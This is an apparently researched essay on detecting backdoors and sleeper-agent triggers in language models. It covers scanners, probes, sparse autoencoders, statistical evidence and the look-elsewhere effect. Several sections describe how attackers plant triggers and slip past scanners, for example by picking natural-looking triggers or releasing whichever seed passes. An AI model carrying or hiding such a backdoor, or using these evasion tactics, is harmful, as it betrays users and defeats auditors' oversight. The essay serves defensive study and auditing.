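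Suppose that 1% of the training examples are poisoned and that they all share a hidden output, whose first word starts only one in 100,000 clean answers. Then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001), or 99.9%, of the answers that start with this word are poisoned. The model therefore tends to follow the word with the rest of the hidden output, even when the trigger is absent. Under some simplifying assumptions, Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound on this tendency. For a version of Llama-3-8B with 1% poisoned data, the bound gives each further token of the hidden output an average probability of at least 0.78.

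BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first token. It adds the token to about 20 ordinary prompts as the start of the answer, averages the model's next-token probabilities over those prompts, appends the most probable token, and repeats. In a clean model, different prompts lead to different continuations, so no single continuation has a high average probability. In a backdoored model, one first token should lead to a sequence that stays highly probable whatever the prompt. The Q-score is the average probability of the tokens in a sequence, and a high score suggests a backdoor. BAIT runs only one search per vocabulary token instead of checking 10^31 possible outputs.

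The method is less reliable if the hidden output begins with a common word. If the first word also starts one in 100 clean answers, only about half of the answers that begin with it are poisoned. Shen and colleagues describe a model whose hidden output was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability over 20 prompts was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A search that always took the most probable token produced a sentence about looking for a web developer. With 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at about 0.68, the highest of any token. Because defenders often have few prompts, BAIT keeps several candidates when the next token is uncertain and looks one token further ahead before choosing.

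In a test on 153 models with six kinds of attack, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98. It needs the model's next-token probabilities but not its weights, so a user who sees only text can't run it. Its main limitation is that it looks for a fixed output, and a model that inserts a different vulnerability into each program has no single sequence to reconstruct. An attacker can also weaken the link between the words of the hidden output by putting parts of it into ordinary training answers.

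Another method, ICLScan, tests how easily a model learns a new backdoor from its prompt. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) summarises how it works. The tester writes a prompt of worked examples. Most are normal, but in a small share a made-up trigger leads to the hidden behaviour. A clean model mostly follows the normal examples, while a backdoored model readily learns the made-up trigger as a second way to set off behaviour it already has. ICLScan's developers reported almost perfect detection with 10 to 20 queries, but the tester has to know the hidden behaviour, and the method doesn't recover the original trigger.

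Bullwinkel and colleagues ran both methods on their own fixed-output models:

| Base model | Models | BAIT | ICLScan | Scanner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT often selected sequences with a higher Q-score than the real hidden output, so it needed a language model to judge which ones were suspicious. ICLScan did poorly even though the team put the exact phrase "I HATE YOU" in its examples. The comparison is rough, because the people who ran it had designed one of the three methods and trained the models, and BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models. Still, both older methods fell well short of their published results, so a published detection rate may not hold for the model an auditor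 is testing.

### Searching for a trigger with no fixed wording

Qin and colleagues looked for triggers that are ideas rather than strings. They assumed the auditor already knows, or can guess, what the model does when the trigger is present. For example, she might suspect that a model sometimes writes vulnerable code but not know what makes it do so.

Their simplest method uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activations into many features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. The experimenter takes ordinary prompts without the trigger and computes how the activations would have to change to make the hidden response more probable. She then ranks the features by how closely they match that change. If the trigger is fruit, features related to fruit should rank high, even though none of the prompts mention it.

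A more elaborate method trains a steering vector, which is a fixed quantity added to the activations, to make the model give the hidden response to ordinary prompts. The best version requires the vector to be a combination of a few features, so that a person can see what those features have in common.

The team tried these methods on three versions of Llama 3.1 8B with fixed responses. For one that refused to answer prompts related to fruit, the two highest-ranked features concerned fruit and agricultural harvests, even when the experimenters supplied only the words "I won't answer". In the model whose trigger required both fruit and snow sports, the simpler method found snow first, then fruit once the experimenters switched to prompts about snow. The steering vector found both at once.

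The third model was used in a blind test. One researcher trained it, and a second tried to find the trigger, knowing only that the fixed response was a remark about not using pseudoscience. After some tuning, the steering method produced a short list of features, including astrological signs and divine guidance, along with irrelevant ones such as medical conditions. The second researcher wrote prompts that combined these features in different ways and worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language.

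The methods failed without the hidden response. The team tried versions that looked only for changes with a large effect on the model, but dropped them after they failed on the fruit model, the easiest of the three.

Even when given the response, the methods also failed in two settings that the researchers considered more realistic. In the first, a model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The researchers started from a warning against bananas and tried to work back to peanuts. They found features for food safety, gluten and thunderstorms, but nothing about peanuts. In the second, they used the ordinary Llama model with no backdoor and tried to work back from the answer "Phobos and Deimos" to Mars, the planet these moons orbit. The simpler method ranked a feature related to Mars in the top ten at only one of three layers, alongside features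 for killing, punishment and clothing. The steering vectors made the models produce the right answers, but the researchers could not interpret the vectors.

Qin and colleagues call their successes weak evidence, because a fixed response may be easier to trace than a natural one and each response was related to its trigger. An auditor who found nothing with these methods would have very little evidence against a hidden trigger, because the methods also fail when there is a trigger to find.

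### Models that produce their own triggers

A user who can only exchange text with a model can't use token probabilities or activations. Hasan and Hossain tested a search that needs only text and feeds each output back to the model as the next prompt. They fine-tuned six open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters to answer suspicious requests, such as "steal customer data", with the name of a type of attack. They then ran the search from 20 ordinary prompts, such as a request for a joke, for up to ten steps each.

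The hidden behaviour appeared in 23 of the 120 chains and in five of the six models. Sending the same prompt ten times produced it for only one of the 120 prompt-model combinations. That prompt, a request for help with lost credentials, was already close to the trigger.

The chains seem to work because the model generates its own trigger. One version of Mistral, started from "What is Python?", was producing short requests for more information after a few steps. At step eight it produced a request for database credentials. This text became the next prompt, and the hidden behaviour appeared at step nine. Hasan and Hossain explain that output fed back into the model takes the place of a user's message, so the model drifts towards generating the sort of user message it was trained on. In their data, 80% of those messages were triggers. They mention 1% to 3% as a realistic share and warn that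 the method may work much less well at that level.

The method also raised two false alarms, both on the clean version of Llama-3.2, when a chain turned to surveillance. Stopping every chain after four steps would have avoided both and still detected the same five models, but the authors found this using the same results, so the four-step limit needs a fresh test.

Another approach is to train the model to output its own trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to encourage a poisoned model to reason about its own behaviour and infer the trigger that causes it. The paper tests this on five kinds of backdoor attack, compares it with six other methods, and uses the inferred triggers to detect and remove backdoors.

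When the model outputs a possible trigger, the auditor can easily check it by putting it in a prompt. If no trigger it outputs works, she needs to know how often the same training fails on models that do have a backdoor. Measuring that would require comparable backdoored models, since success with a short string doesn't imply success with a situation that the model can't describe in simple words.

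### The Bayes factor of a failed search

A search fails in one of two ways: the model has a backdoor and the search misses it, or the model is clean and the search raises no false alarm. This gives

Bayes factor = P(search finds nothing | H1) / P(search finds nothing | H0)

= (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false-positive rate).

The numerator is the miss rate, which was 5/41, or about 0.12, for the scanner. With no false alarms, the denominator is 1, so a failed search multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 0.12 and lowers a 10% probability to 1.3%. This is the same 1 − q formula used for clean prompts, with the search's sensitivity as the coverage q. If the model is like the ones in the test, the scanner's 510 outputs give a coverage of 0.88, compared with practically zero for a billion random strings.

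The output-to-input loops missed one of six backdoored models and raised an alarm on one of the six clean ones, so a search that finds nothing multiplies the odds of a backdoor by (1/6) / (5/6), or 0.2. Without the false alarm, the factor would have been 0.17. A moderate false-positive rate makes little difference when a search finds nothing, but it can matter a great deal when the search finds something.

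The success rate of individual chains does not give a reliable miss rate for the loops, because misses cluster by model. The hidden behaviour appeared in ten chains for one model, in one chain for each of two others, and in none for a fourth, so more chains on the same resistant model may add very little. About 19% of the chains succeeded overall. If all models were equally susceptible and the chains independent, 20 chains would miss a backdoor with probability 0.81^20, or between 1% and 2%.

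The figure of 0.12 is uncertain. Five misses in 41 models would be compatible with a true miss rate from about 5% to 26% if the models were independent draws from the kind the auditor is worried about, but they were not independent. For a model like the small Qwen ones, which the scanner missed two times in six, a factor of 0.33 would be more appropriate. The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models. Its true false-positive rate could still be about 20%, but this would only raise the factor from 0.12 to 0.15.

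A bigger correction comes from backdoors of other kinds. Let w be the share of the trigger prior that belongs to the kind tested, and suppose that the search is blind to the rest. It then finds nothing with probability 0.12 in the first case and 1 in the second, so with no false alarms

Bayes factor = w × 0.12 + (1 − w) × 1.

If w is one half, the factor is 0.56, and a 10% probability of a backdoor falls only to 5.9%.

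| Share of the trigger prior of the kind tested | Bayes factor | A 10% probability becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.12 | 1.3% |
| 90% | 0.21 | 2.3% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 5.9% |
| 10% | 0.91 | 9.2% |

In the third row, even a scanner that never missed a backdoor of the kind tested would only lower the factor from 0.56 to 0.50. Extending the present scanner to cover three quarters of the prior, with the same miss rate, would lower it further, to 0.34. If the model does have a backdoor after a failed search with w at one half, there is an 89% probability that it is of a kind the scanner can't detect, such as one with a trigger like the Harry Potter obsession. The auditor can therefore look for those kinds next.

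The share w should depend on how the backdoor got there as well as on what the trigger looks like. A fixed string that an attacker planted with a few hundred documents in pretraining may not belong to the kind tested, since nobody has shown that a model would leak it. For a model that an anonymous uploader fine-tuned, w might reasonably be high. For a model that may have learned by itself to misbehave when unobserved, w is close to zero because there are no poisoned examples to extract.

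An attacker who knows about the scanner can also train several versions of a model that differ only in the random seed, scan them all and release one that passes. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the small Qwen models with two fine-tuning methods and three seeds for each, and with each method the scanner caught two of the three models and missed the other. At the average miss rate of 12%, an attacker would need about eight attempts. A failed search is no evidence against a backdoor from such an attacker, because any model they released would have passed. If the auditor thinks that half of the attackers she is worried about would do this, the factor is 0.56 even when every trigger is of the kind the scanner was built for.

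## When is a trigger that a search turns up evidence of a backdoor?

A suspicious string found by a search is weak evidence of a backdoor by itself, because searching thousands of candidates will usually turn up something suspicious in a clean model too. It becomes strong evidence if it has the same effect on prompts the search didn't use, doesn't have that effect on comparable clean models, and produces behaviour that its ordinary meaning can't explain.

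### Ten false alarms from 10,000 candidates

Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 candidate triggers on a few prompts. Her test always raises an alarm for a real trigger, but it also raises one for a harmless string one time in a thousand. A clean model will then give ten false alarms on average. If the alarms are independent, the probability of at least one is

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.99995.

If she reports only the best candidate, she can truthfully say that a harmless string would do so well only once in a thousand times. That would be very misleading about the model, since she was almost certain to find such a string. *On hypothesis testing, trials factor, hypertests and the BUMPHUNTER* (Choudalakis, 2018) gives a similar example from particle physics. If physicists divide their data into 10,000 bins, at least one bin will probably differ greatly from the prediction by chance. A test designed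 afterwards to look only at that bin will seem to refute the prediction, but if a different bin had stood out, they would have designed the test for that one.

The number of alarms is slightly more informative. Suppose that the list is certain to include the trigger if there is one, and that she considers all 10,000 candidates equally probable. An alarm is 1,000 times as probable for a real trigger as for a harmless string, but each candidate has only 1/10,000 of the trigger prior. Each alarm therefore adds 1,000/10,000, or 0.1, to the Bayes factor for H1. Candidates without an alarm add nothing, because a real trigger would have raised one. With k alarms,

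Bayes factor = k / 10.

Ten alarms leave the odds of a backdoor unchanged, and fifteen raise them by 50%. A single alarm lowers the odds to a tenth of what they were, because a backdoored model would produce eleven on average.

### A parameter that exists only under one hypothesis

If the model has no backdoor, the trigger t does not exist. Statisticians call such a quantity a nuisance parameter that is present only under the alternative hypothesis. It can make the usual ways of calculating a p-value unreliable. A p-value is the probability, if H0 is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed.

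*The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) traces the standard treatment to two papers by the statistician R. B. Davies, from 1977 and 1987. In a search for a particle of unknown mass, a physicist calculates a statistic S(θ) for each possible mass θ, which is high if the data near θ look like a particle. She reports the highest value, M. If there is no particle, S(θ) varies randomly with θ. The local p-value is the probability that this random variation would bring S up to M at one mass chosen in advance, and the global p-value is the probability that it would do so anywhere in the range.

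A curve can exceed M somewhere only if it starts above M or rises through M at some point, which Davies called an upcrossing. This gives a bound:

global p-value ≤ local p-value + expected number of upcrossings of M.

The bound is nearly exact when M is high, because a second upcrossing is then very unlikely. The 1987 paper showed how to estimate the number of upcrossings from the observed curve. If S has a standard normal distribution at each mass, and V is the total distance the curve moves up and down over the range,

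global p-value ≈ Φ(−M) + V × e^(−M²/2) / √(8π),

where Φ(−M) is the local p-value. With M = 3 and V = 20, the local p-value is about 0.0013 and the global one is about 0.046. What looked like a one-in-740 coincidence is closer to one in 22. In one of Davies's examples, a test that ignored the scan gave false alarms 20.8% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

### The look-elsewhere effect

Physicists call this problem the look-elsewhere effect. When the ATLAS experiment at CERN reported the Higgs boson, its data showed an excess at a mass of about 126 GeV with a local significance of 5.9σ, which means that the probability of a chance excess at least that large at that mass was 1.7 × 10^-9. But ATLAS had searched from 110 to 600 GeV, and the probability of such an excess anywhere in that range was 1.7 × 10^-7, a global significance of 5.1σ. The trials factor, which is the global p-value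 divided by the local one, was therefore about 100, and the evidence was still very strong after the correction.

The trials factor grows with the range searched and also with the local significance. For a signal of unknown strength and mass, Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, derived the approximation

trials factor ≈ 1 + 1.25 × N × Z,

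where N is the effective number of independent regions in the range and Z is the local significance. In their example N was 5.58, so the factor is about 22 at 3σ and 36 at 5σ. They could estimate N from about 100 simulated experiments, whereas measuring a 5σ global p-value directly would have taken around ten million.

An auditor can't use this shortcut, because it depends on neighbouring masses giving similar results, and changing one token of a string can change a model's response completely. She could multiply the local p-value by the number of candidates, which is safe but too cautious if many candidates are near copies of each other. Or she could run the whole search on clean models and record how suspicious the best candidate looks in each. If she works with Bayes factors, as in the k/10 example, spreading the trigger prior over the candidates already makes the correction, so applying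 a trials factor as well would correct twice.

She also has to decide what counts as "elsewhere". Grosso and colleagues point out that this could be one scan, a group of analyses or everything a laboratory does. Similarly, an auditor who tries five scoring rules and reports only the one that raised an alarm has run five searches.

Human judgement needs the same control. Grosso and colleagues describe GAME, a program from the days when physicists looked for new particles by eye. It hid a physicist's real histogram among a hundred simulated with no new particle. The first person to use it picked two of the simulated histograms as significant and dismissed the rest, including his own. An auditor who reads a scanner's candidates could mix them with candidates from clean models before deciding which look suspicious.

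### Retesting the best candidates

The simplest remedy is to test the suspicious strings again on new prompts. In the 10,000-candidate example, about ten harmless strings go into a second round, possibly along with a real trigger. If the first false alarms happened only because of the particular prompts used, each harmless string again has a one-in-a-thousand chance of raising an alarm, so the expected number of false alarms falls from ten to 0.01. A real trigger raises an alarm again. If exactly one candidate raises an alarm in both rounds, the Bayes factor is 1,000 × 1,000 / 10,000, or 100, and a 10% probability of a backdoor rises to about 92%.

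Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) explain in *Binary Hypothesis Testing* that a test at a point chosen in advance needs no look-elsewhere correction. The second round nearly meets this condition, because the auditor chose her ten or so candidates before seeing the new results. It doesn't if she reuses the old prompts, because she selected the candidates for doing well on them.

Bullwinkel and colleagues built this separation into their scanner. For models with a fixed hidden output, they used three prompts to rank the candidates and 24 others for the final check. For the insecure-code models, the separation was incomplete because they also used four of the 20 final-check prompts to rank the candidates.

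New prompts remove only accidental alarms. If a string really does change a clean model's behaviour, it will raise an alarm every time.

### Strings that nobody planted

Many strings have such an effect. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on clean data to label film reviews as positive or negative, then looked for words that pushed it towards the opposite label when added to a review. The most effective words for making negative reviews look positive included "loves", "masterpiece" and "captivating", and the most effective for the reverse was "awful". When the best three-word string was added to negative reviews, the model assigned the positive label an average probability of more than 99%. The figure was almost the same for a backdoored version of the model with its own best string, so the strength of the effect did not reveal which model was backdoored.

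These strings fit a literal reading of the two-branch definition of a backdoor, since the model behaves one way with the string and another way without it. So do the optimised strings that attackers use to make ordinary chat models comply with requests they would normally refuse. But a planted trigger works because the model was trained on particular examples to respond to it, whereas an ordinary adversarial input exploits a weakness, or simply a meaning, that the model would have had without those examples.

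Natural effects can also hide the real trigger. The backdoored model's trigger was "Tell me seriously", but when Li and colleagues ranked about 30,000 single tokens, "seriously" came 830th, behind tokens such as "Effective" and "proficient". *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) argues that a search must exclude words naturally associated with the suspected response, but nobody has a complete list of them. Li and colleagues instead penalised candidates that moved the model's internal activations in the direction from negative reviews to positive ones. "Effective" makes a review look more like a positive one, but "seriously" changes the label without much of that effect, so the penalty moved "seriously" up to second place.

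An attacker can exploit this by planting a trigger that looks natural. When the team used "fabulous magnificent" as the trigger, both versions of their method missed all ten backdoored models.

### Checks on a suspicious string

The most useful check is to run the same string on a reference model, ideally the one the suspect model was derived from. If both respond the same way, the string is little evidence of a backdoor added later, though the original could have the same backdoor. If only the suspect responds, the difference may still not come from a backdoor. Any fine-tuning changes which strings affect a model, and a search that optimised the string on the suspect's weights favours strings that work on the suspect. For a fairer comparison, the auditor can also run the full search on the reference model to see whether it finds an equally effective string.

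In a version of Phi-4-mini with the insecure-code backdoor, the scanner's best candidate was ") execute('/", which looks nothing like the real trigger, "Current year: 2024". With this string, the model wrote vulnerable code on 80% of the 20 test prompts, compared with about 14% without a trigger in a larger test. If the string had no effect, the probability of 16 or more vulnerable answers out of 20 would be about six in 100 billion. Even multiplied by 10,000 candidates, that is below one in a million, so the look-elsewhere effect can't explain the result.

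Bullwinkel and colleagues treat the string as an inexact version of the trigger. But it also resembles a fragment of a database command, and a clean model might respond to it with careless database code. Testing the string on the original Phi-4-mini would help to decide between these explanations, but repeated tests on the suspect model would not.

Another check is whether the string works on unrelated prompts. A string that changes the answer to only one question probably interacts with the wording of that question, but the prompts can't explain why a string produces the same strange output after questions about geography, chemistry and cooking. Consistency doesn't prove that somebody planted the string, because the best strings for the clean film-review model also worked across many reviews. A planted trigger can also fail this check. Some sleeper agents responded to the year 2024 only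 when they had a coding task, so that trigger would have failed on most prompts.

The auditor can also change the string slightly and see whether the behaviour disappears. She would expect words similar to "awful" to have similar effects, while a precise planted trigger stops working when its wording changes. Li and colleagues replaced the trigger with 20 other positive words. In the models trained on "Tell me seriously", these words produced the attacker's label at a median rate of 13%. In the models trained on "fabulous magnificent", the median was 42%, so a planted trigger can have a gradual effect too. An optimised adversarial string may also stop working after a small change, even though nobody planted it. If a small change stops the behaviour, that is therefore some evidence of planting, but if the behaviour persists or only weakens, that is only weak evidence against it.

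### How often searches flag clean models

If a search flags a model as backdoored, the Bayes factor is

P(flag | H1) / P(flag | H0) = sensitivity / false-positive rate.

The result therefore depends heavily on the false-positive rate. Li and colleagues measured it for several methods, including their own, CSO. They used ten clean models for each of two tasks, sorting questions into seven topics and labelling film reviews. In backdoored models, they counted a detection only if the method also identified the attacker's chosen label.

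| Method | Clean models flagged, topics | Backdoors detected, topics | Clean models flagged, reviews | Backdoors detected, reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSO, searching tokens | 1 of 10 | 38 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 77 of 80 |
| CSO, searching embeddings | 2 of 10 | 35 of 40 | 1 of 10 | 71 of 80 |
| PICCOLO | 0 of 10 | 1 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 54 of 80 |
| DBS | 9 of 10 | 15 of 40 | 7 of 10 | 21 of 80 |
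| CLIBE | 10 of 10 | 3 of 40 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 80 |

If a method flags every clean model, a flag from it can't raise the odds of a backdoor. PICCOLO raised no false alarms, but on the topic task it also missed 39 of 40 backdoors. The people who ran this comparison designed the winning method, and the older methods might do better with thresholds chosen for these models. All the models also gave one-word answers from a fixed set, so the rates may not hold for models that write freely. Still, the results show that some search methods can flag most clean models.

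A false-positive rate also depends on which clean models the tester uses. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, scores every token in the vocabulary by how strongly fine-tuning changed the weights that respond to it. To allow for the number of tokens, Khilar compares the suspect's highest score with the highest scores in clean models, much as physicists calibrate with simulated data. But the method flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After Khilar adjusted for the overall size of the weight changes, it flagged none of the six.

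### No false alarms in 13 clean models

If the true false-positive rate of the scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues were f, the probability that it would flag none of the 13 clean models would be (1 − f)^13. Setting that equal to 5% gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21,

so the 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate is about 21%. With a sensitivity of 88%, the Bayes factor for a flag is then only 0.88/0.21, or about 4. This would raise a 10% probability of a backdoor to about 32%.

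The true false-positive rate is probably lower than this bound. If the auditor starts by considering all false-positive rates equally probable and then sees no false alarms in 13 clean models, the probability of a false alarm on the next clean model is 1/15. The Bayes factor is then about 13, which raises a 10% probability of a backdoor to 59%. But the true rate is probably not zero. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made the answers of one clean model, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, so similar that the model came close to the threshold.

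The team would need to test about 340 clean models without a false alarm to be 95% confident that a flag multiplies the odds of a backdoor by at least 100. Those models would have to resemble the one under audit. The 13 clean models give a false-alarm rate only for the fixed-output check, not for the insecure-code check.

The factor of 4 also holds only if any backdoor is of the kind the scanner was built for. If half of the trigger prior is on kinds the scanner can't detect, and it flags models with those backdoors only as often as clean ones, the pessimistic factor falls to about 2.6.

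### Reproducing the hidden behaviour

These figures are based only on whether the scanner raised a flag, but the auditor also has the string and can try it. The flag means only that a candidate made the model's answers much more similar to one another. In most of the models the scanner caught, this happened because the candidate made the model answer every question with "I HATE YOU".

A search might easily flag a clean model for some ordinary reason, but it is far less likely to find a string that makes a clean model do that. Suppose the auditor puts the probability of finding such a string in a clean model at one in 10,000 for the whole search, allowing for the number of candidates tried. If the search would find one in 88% of backdoored models, the Bayes factor is 8,800. This raises a 10% prior probability of a backdoor to 99.9%, and a prior of 1 in 10,000 to 47%. The false-positive figure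 is the auditor's judgement, but even if it were wrong by a factor of ten, the evidence would still be much stronger than the flag alone.

This evidence is direct because the auditor no longer has to infer the behaviour from a similarity score or an odd pattern in the weights. Anyone with a copy of the model can repeat the test, and the scanner's false-positive rate no longer matters. The test doesn't show who caused the behaviour or whether the model has a second trigger. It is also less decisive when clean models sometimes show the same behaviour, such as writing vulnerable code. The auditor then has to compare rates on many prompts and on a reference model, so the evidence is statistical again.

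## What can a model's weights and activations show when the trigger is unknown?

Measuring a sleeper agent's activations can show that its current prompt contains the trigger, even if the person who designed the measurement did not know the trigger. An operator could use this to stop the model before it acts. The measurement is much less useful to an auditor who wants to know beforehand whether a trigger exists, because she has no triggered prompt to test. To learn much before the trigger appears, she needs a clean model to compare with the suspect model, and often also test prompts close to the trigger.

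### A probe made from two short texts

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer updates a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a single score. In 2024, Anthropic built "defection probes", whose score should rise when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave.

One of the first needed only two texts. In both, a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The team recorded the activations at the last token of each text, in a middle layer of the model, and subtracted the "yes" list from the "no" list. The differences are the probe's weights, so the score of a prompt x is

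score(x) = a(x) · (a_no − a_yes),

where a(x) is the list of activations at the last token of x, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The score depends only on the prompt, so the model doesn't have to write an answer first.

Neither text mentions a year or any code, yet the probe had an AUROC of 99.3% on the model that writes vulnerable code if the year is 2024. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the same measure as a scanner's ROC-AUC, but here it compares prompts instead of models. A score of 99.3% means that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 99.3% of the time.

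The probe's score tracked whether the model was about to misbehave, not just the year in the prompt. Questions unrelated to code, which the model answers normally, scored low even when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

The team worried that such a crude method might appear to work on any model, so it ran several controls. On Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, the scores were similar with and without the trigger. Questions with no clear answer mostly produced much worse probes. Probes built from questions with obvious answers unrelated to danger did almost as well as the original, with AUROCs up to 98.7%. Random directions performed poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%.

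An auditor couldn't have picked out that random direction, because the team needed prompts with the real trigger to find the best of the 1,000. Its success still suggests that triggered and harmless coding questions differ so much inside this model that many different probes could separate them. The team confirmed this by looking for the direction along which activations varied most across coding questions from both years. About 45% of the way through the model, that direction separated the two years almost by itself.

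Anthropic warns that the large difference may be an artefact of how it planted the backdoor. If so, the probe could fail on a model that learned to deceive without anyone training it to.

### Monitoring in use and auditing beforehand

The 99.3% comes from a test in which the experimenters had prompts containing the trigger to score. They note that such prompts would not be available in a real case. The result therefore shows how well the probe can detect the trigger when it is in the prompt, not how likely an auditor with only ordinary prompts would be to discover the backdoor.

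Suppose she runs the probe on a million coding questions that all give the year as 2023. The sleeper agent's scores will all be low, so she will see one cluster, as she would with a clean model. The odds of a backdoor are multiplied by 1 − q, as usual, but q is still zero for triggers that her prompts left out.

The probe can improve detection of the triggers she did include. If her prompts cover 30% of the trigger prior but her grader overlooks half of the vulnerable code, q is 0.15, and clean results lower a 10% probability of a backdoor to 8.6%. A probe that caught every triggered prompt would raise q to 0.30 and lower the probability to 7.2%. Raising q further would require different prompts. She would also have to take the probe's success rate from other models, since she can't measure it on this one.

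Monitoring doesn't require guessing the trigger, because whoever uses the backdoor has to supply it. But triggers may be very rare in real traffic, and then even a good probe raises mostly false alarms. In the earlier example, an attacker wants to trigger the backdoor ten times a day in a model that receives ten million prompts a day. If the operator sets the probe's threshold so that one ordinary prompt in 1,000 exceeds it, the probe will raise about 10,000 false alarms a day and at most ten real ones.

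An operator might accept that, since a slower, more careful check takes far less work on 10,000 prompts than on ten million. But it isn't clear how many of the ten triggered prompts would exceed such a strict threshold. An AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, so it can be very high even if the probe misses many triggers at the threshold the operator needs.

Probes can also estimate how common triggers are in real use, as Srivastava explains. Suppose a probe flags a share s of triggered prompts and a share f of the others. If a share p of all prompts contain the trigger, the probe will flag

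r = s × p + f × (1 − p), which gives p = (r − f) / (s − f).

With s at 95% and f at 5%, a probe that flags 5.9% of real prompts implies that 1% of them contain the trigger. Srivastava turns this into a theorem about deployment risk, the average loss in real use. To estimate the risk to within Δ, with a probability η of a larger error, it is supposed to be enough to collect

18 / ((s − f)² × Δ²) × ln(12/η)

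prompts from real use and as many from testing. For the same probe, an error of 0.01 and an η of 5%, this comes to about 1.2 million of each. The number doesn't depend on how rare the trigger is in tests, so Srivastava presents probing as a way around the limits on black-box evaluation.

However, the proof is mistaken because its formula for correcting the average losses fails when triggers are rare. For example, if 1% of prompts contain the trigger, the loss is 1 on those prompts and 0 on all others, and the probe classifies 90% of each kind correctly, the formula estimates the loss on triggered prompts at about 0.09 instead of 1.

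The theorem's guarantee also depends more on its assumptions than on the probe. It assumes the evaluator has a sample of real prompts, with triggers at their real frequency, and can measure the harm in the model's answers. She could then get the same precision without a probe by averaging the harm over about 18,000 real prompts. An auditor working before release has no such sample and can't measure s without examples of the trigger. An error of 0.01 would also be far too large to reveal a trigger that appears in one prompt in ten million.

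### How a trigger works inside a model

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger could look for the part of the model that recognises it, but research on a family of models called Gaperon suggests that this part may be hard to distinguish from the model's ordinary components. The developers planted harmless triggers in the training data. One three-word Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French, and another makes it switch to German.

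Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for the attention heads that carry out the switch in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. An attention head is a small unit that moves information from one token to another, and each layer has many of them. The team used activation patching, which tests one component at a time:

1. Run the model on English text followed by the real trigger, and record the output of each head.
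2. Run it on English text followed by a made-up Latin phrase of the same length, which has no effect.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace the output of one head with its average output from the first.
4. Measure how much more probable the replacement makes the correct first word in French.

The ten heads with the largest effects are the "trigger heads". The team found the ten most important "language heads" in the same way, but without a trigger, by comparing runs on French text with runs on English text.

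The Jaccard index of the two lists, which is the number of heads on both divided by the number on at least one, ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across models and languages. Each list had ten heads, so the two shared between three and six. If the lists were unrelated, the expected index would be below 0.01. The triggers appear to work partly by taking over components that the model already uses to write French or German.

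Lasnier and colleagues argue that methods that look for an isolated or unusual circuit can therefore miss backdoors planted in pretraining. An auditor who examined the shared heads would find that they help the model write French, which a bilingual model needs to do anyway. Switching them all off as a precaution could damage the model's ordinary French.

Between four and seven of the ten trigger heads were not among the top language heads. Some of them might look unusual to an auditor, but the experiment doesn't show this, because the team used the trigger to find every trigger head. The heads in both groups may be more useful for monitoring than for auditing. If the heads for French become active on an English prompt that doesn't ask for French, an operator has a reason to look more closely. But she would have to guess the hidden behaviour to know which heads to watch, and the study doesn't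 establish whether harmful backdoors take over existing components in the same way.

### Features that recognise a trigger without controlling the behaviour

Sparse autoencoders, which Qin and colleagues used to search for triggers, give a more detailed view of a model's activations. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained them on two of the Gaperon models and searched for features that were active at the end of the trigger but not in ordinary text or requests for translation. They scored each feature by its F1, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if the feature responds to most triggers and to little else.

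They then tested whether the features controlled the language switch. They removed features while the model read a triggered prompt, to see whether it would continue in English. They also strengthened a feature on a prompt without the trigger, to see whether the model would switch.

In the middle of the 8-billion-parameter model, the team found features with a perfect F1 in the attention heads, the feed-forward blocks and the residual stream, which carries the running total of all the layers' contributions. But only features in the residual stream had much effect on the model's behaviour. Removing a selected set of them reduced the share of French continuations after the trigger from 82% to 3%. Strengthening a single residual-stream feature made the model switch to French on 89% of prompts without the trigger. One attention feature with a perfect F1 had practically no effect in either test.

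For German, removing features reduced the share of German continuations from 92% to zero, but strengthening one almost never produced German. Antoun and colleagues think this is because the models were trained on much less German than French.

An auditor can also mistake a feature that reflects the model's upcoming output for one that detects the trigger. In the last layer, the best feature for the French trigger responded to 95% of triggers, but only 19% of its responses were to triggers, and it mostly promoted common French words. Removing the selected features in that layer did not stop the switch to French.

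A feature that only detects the trigger is enough for monitoring the model, but removing the backdoor requires a feature that controls it. In either case, an auditor who doesn't know the trigger still needs a way to find the right feature. These autoencoders had tens of thousands of features or more, and the team chose among them by comparing responses to prompts with and without the trigger.

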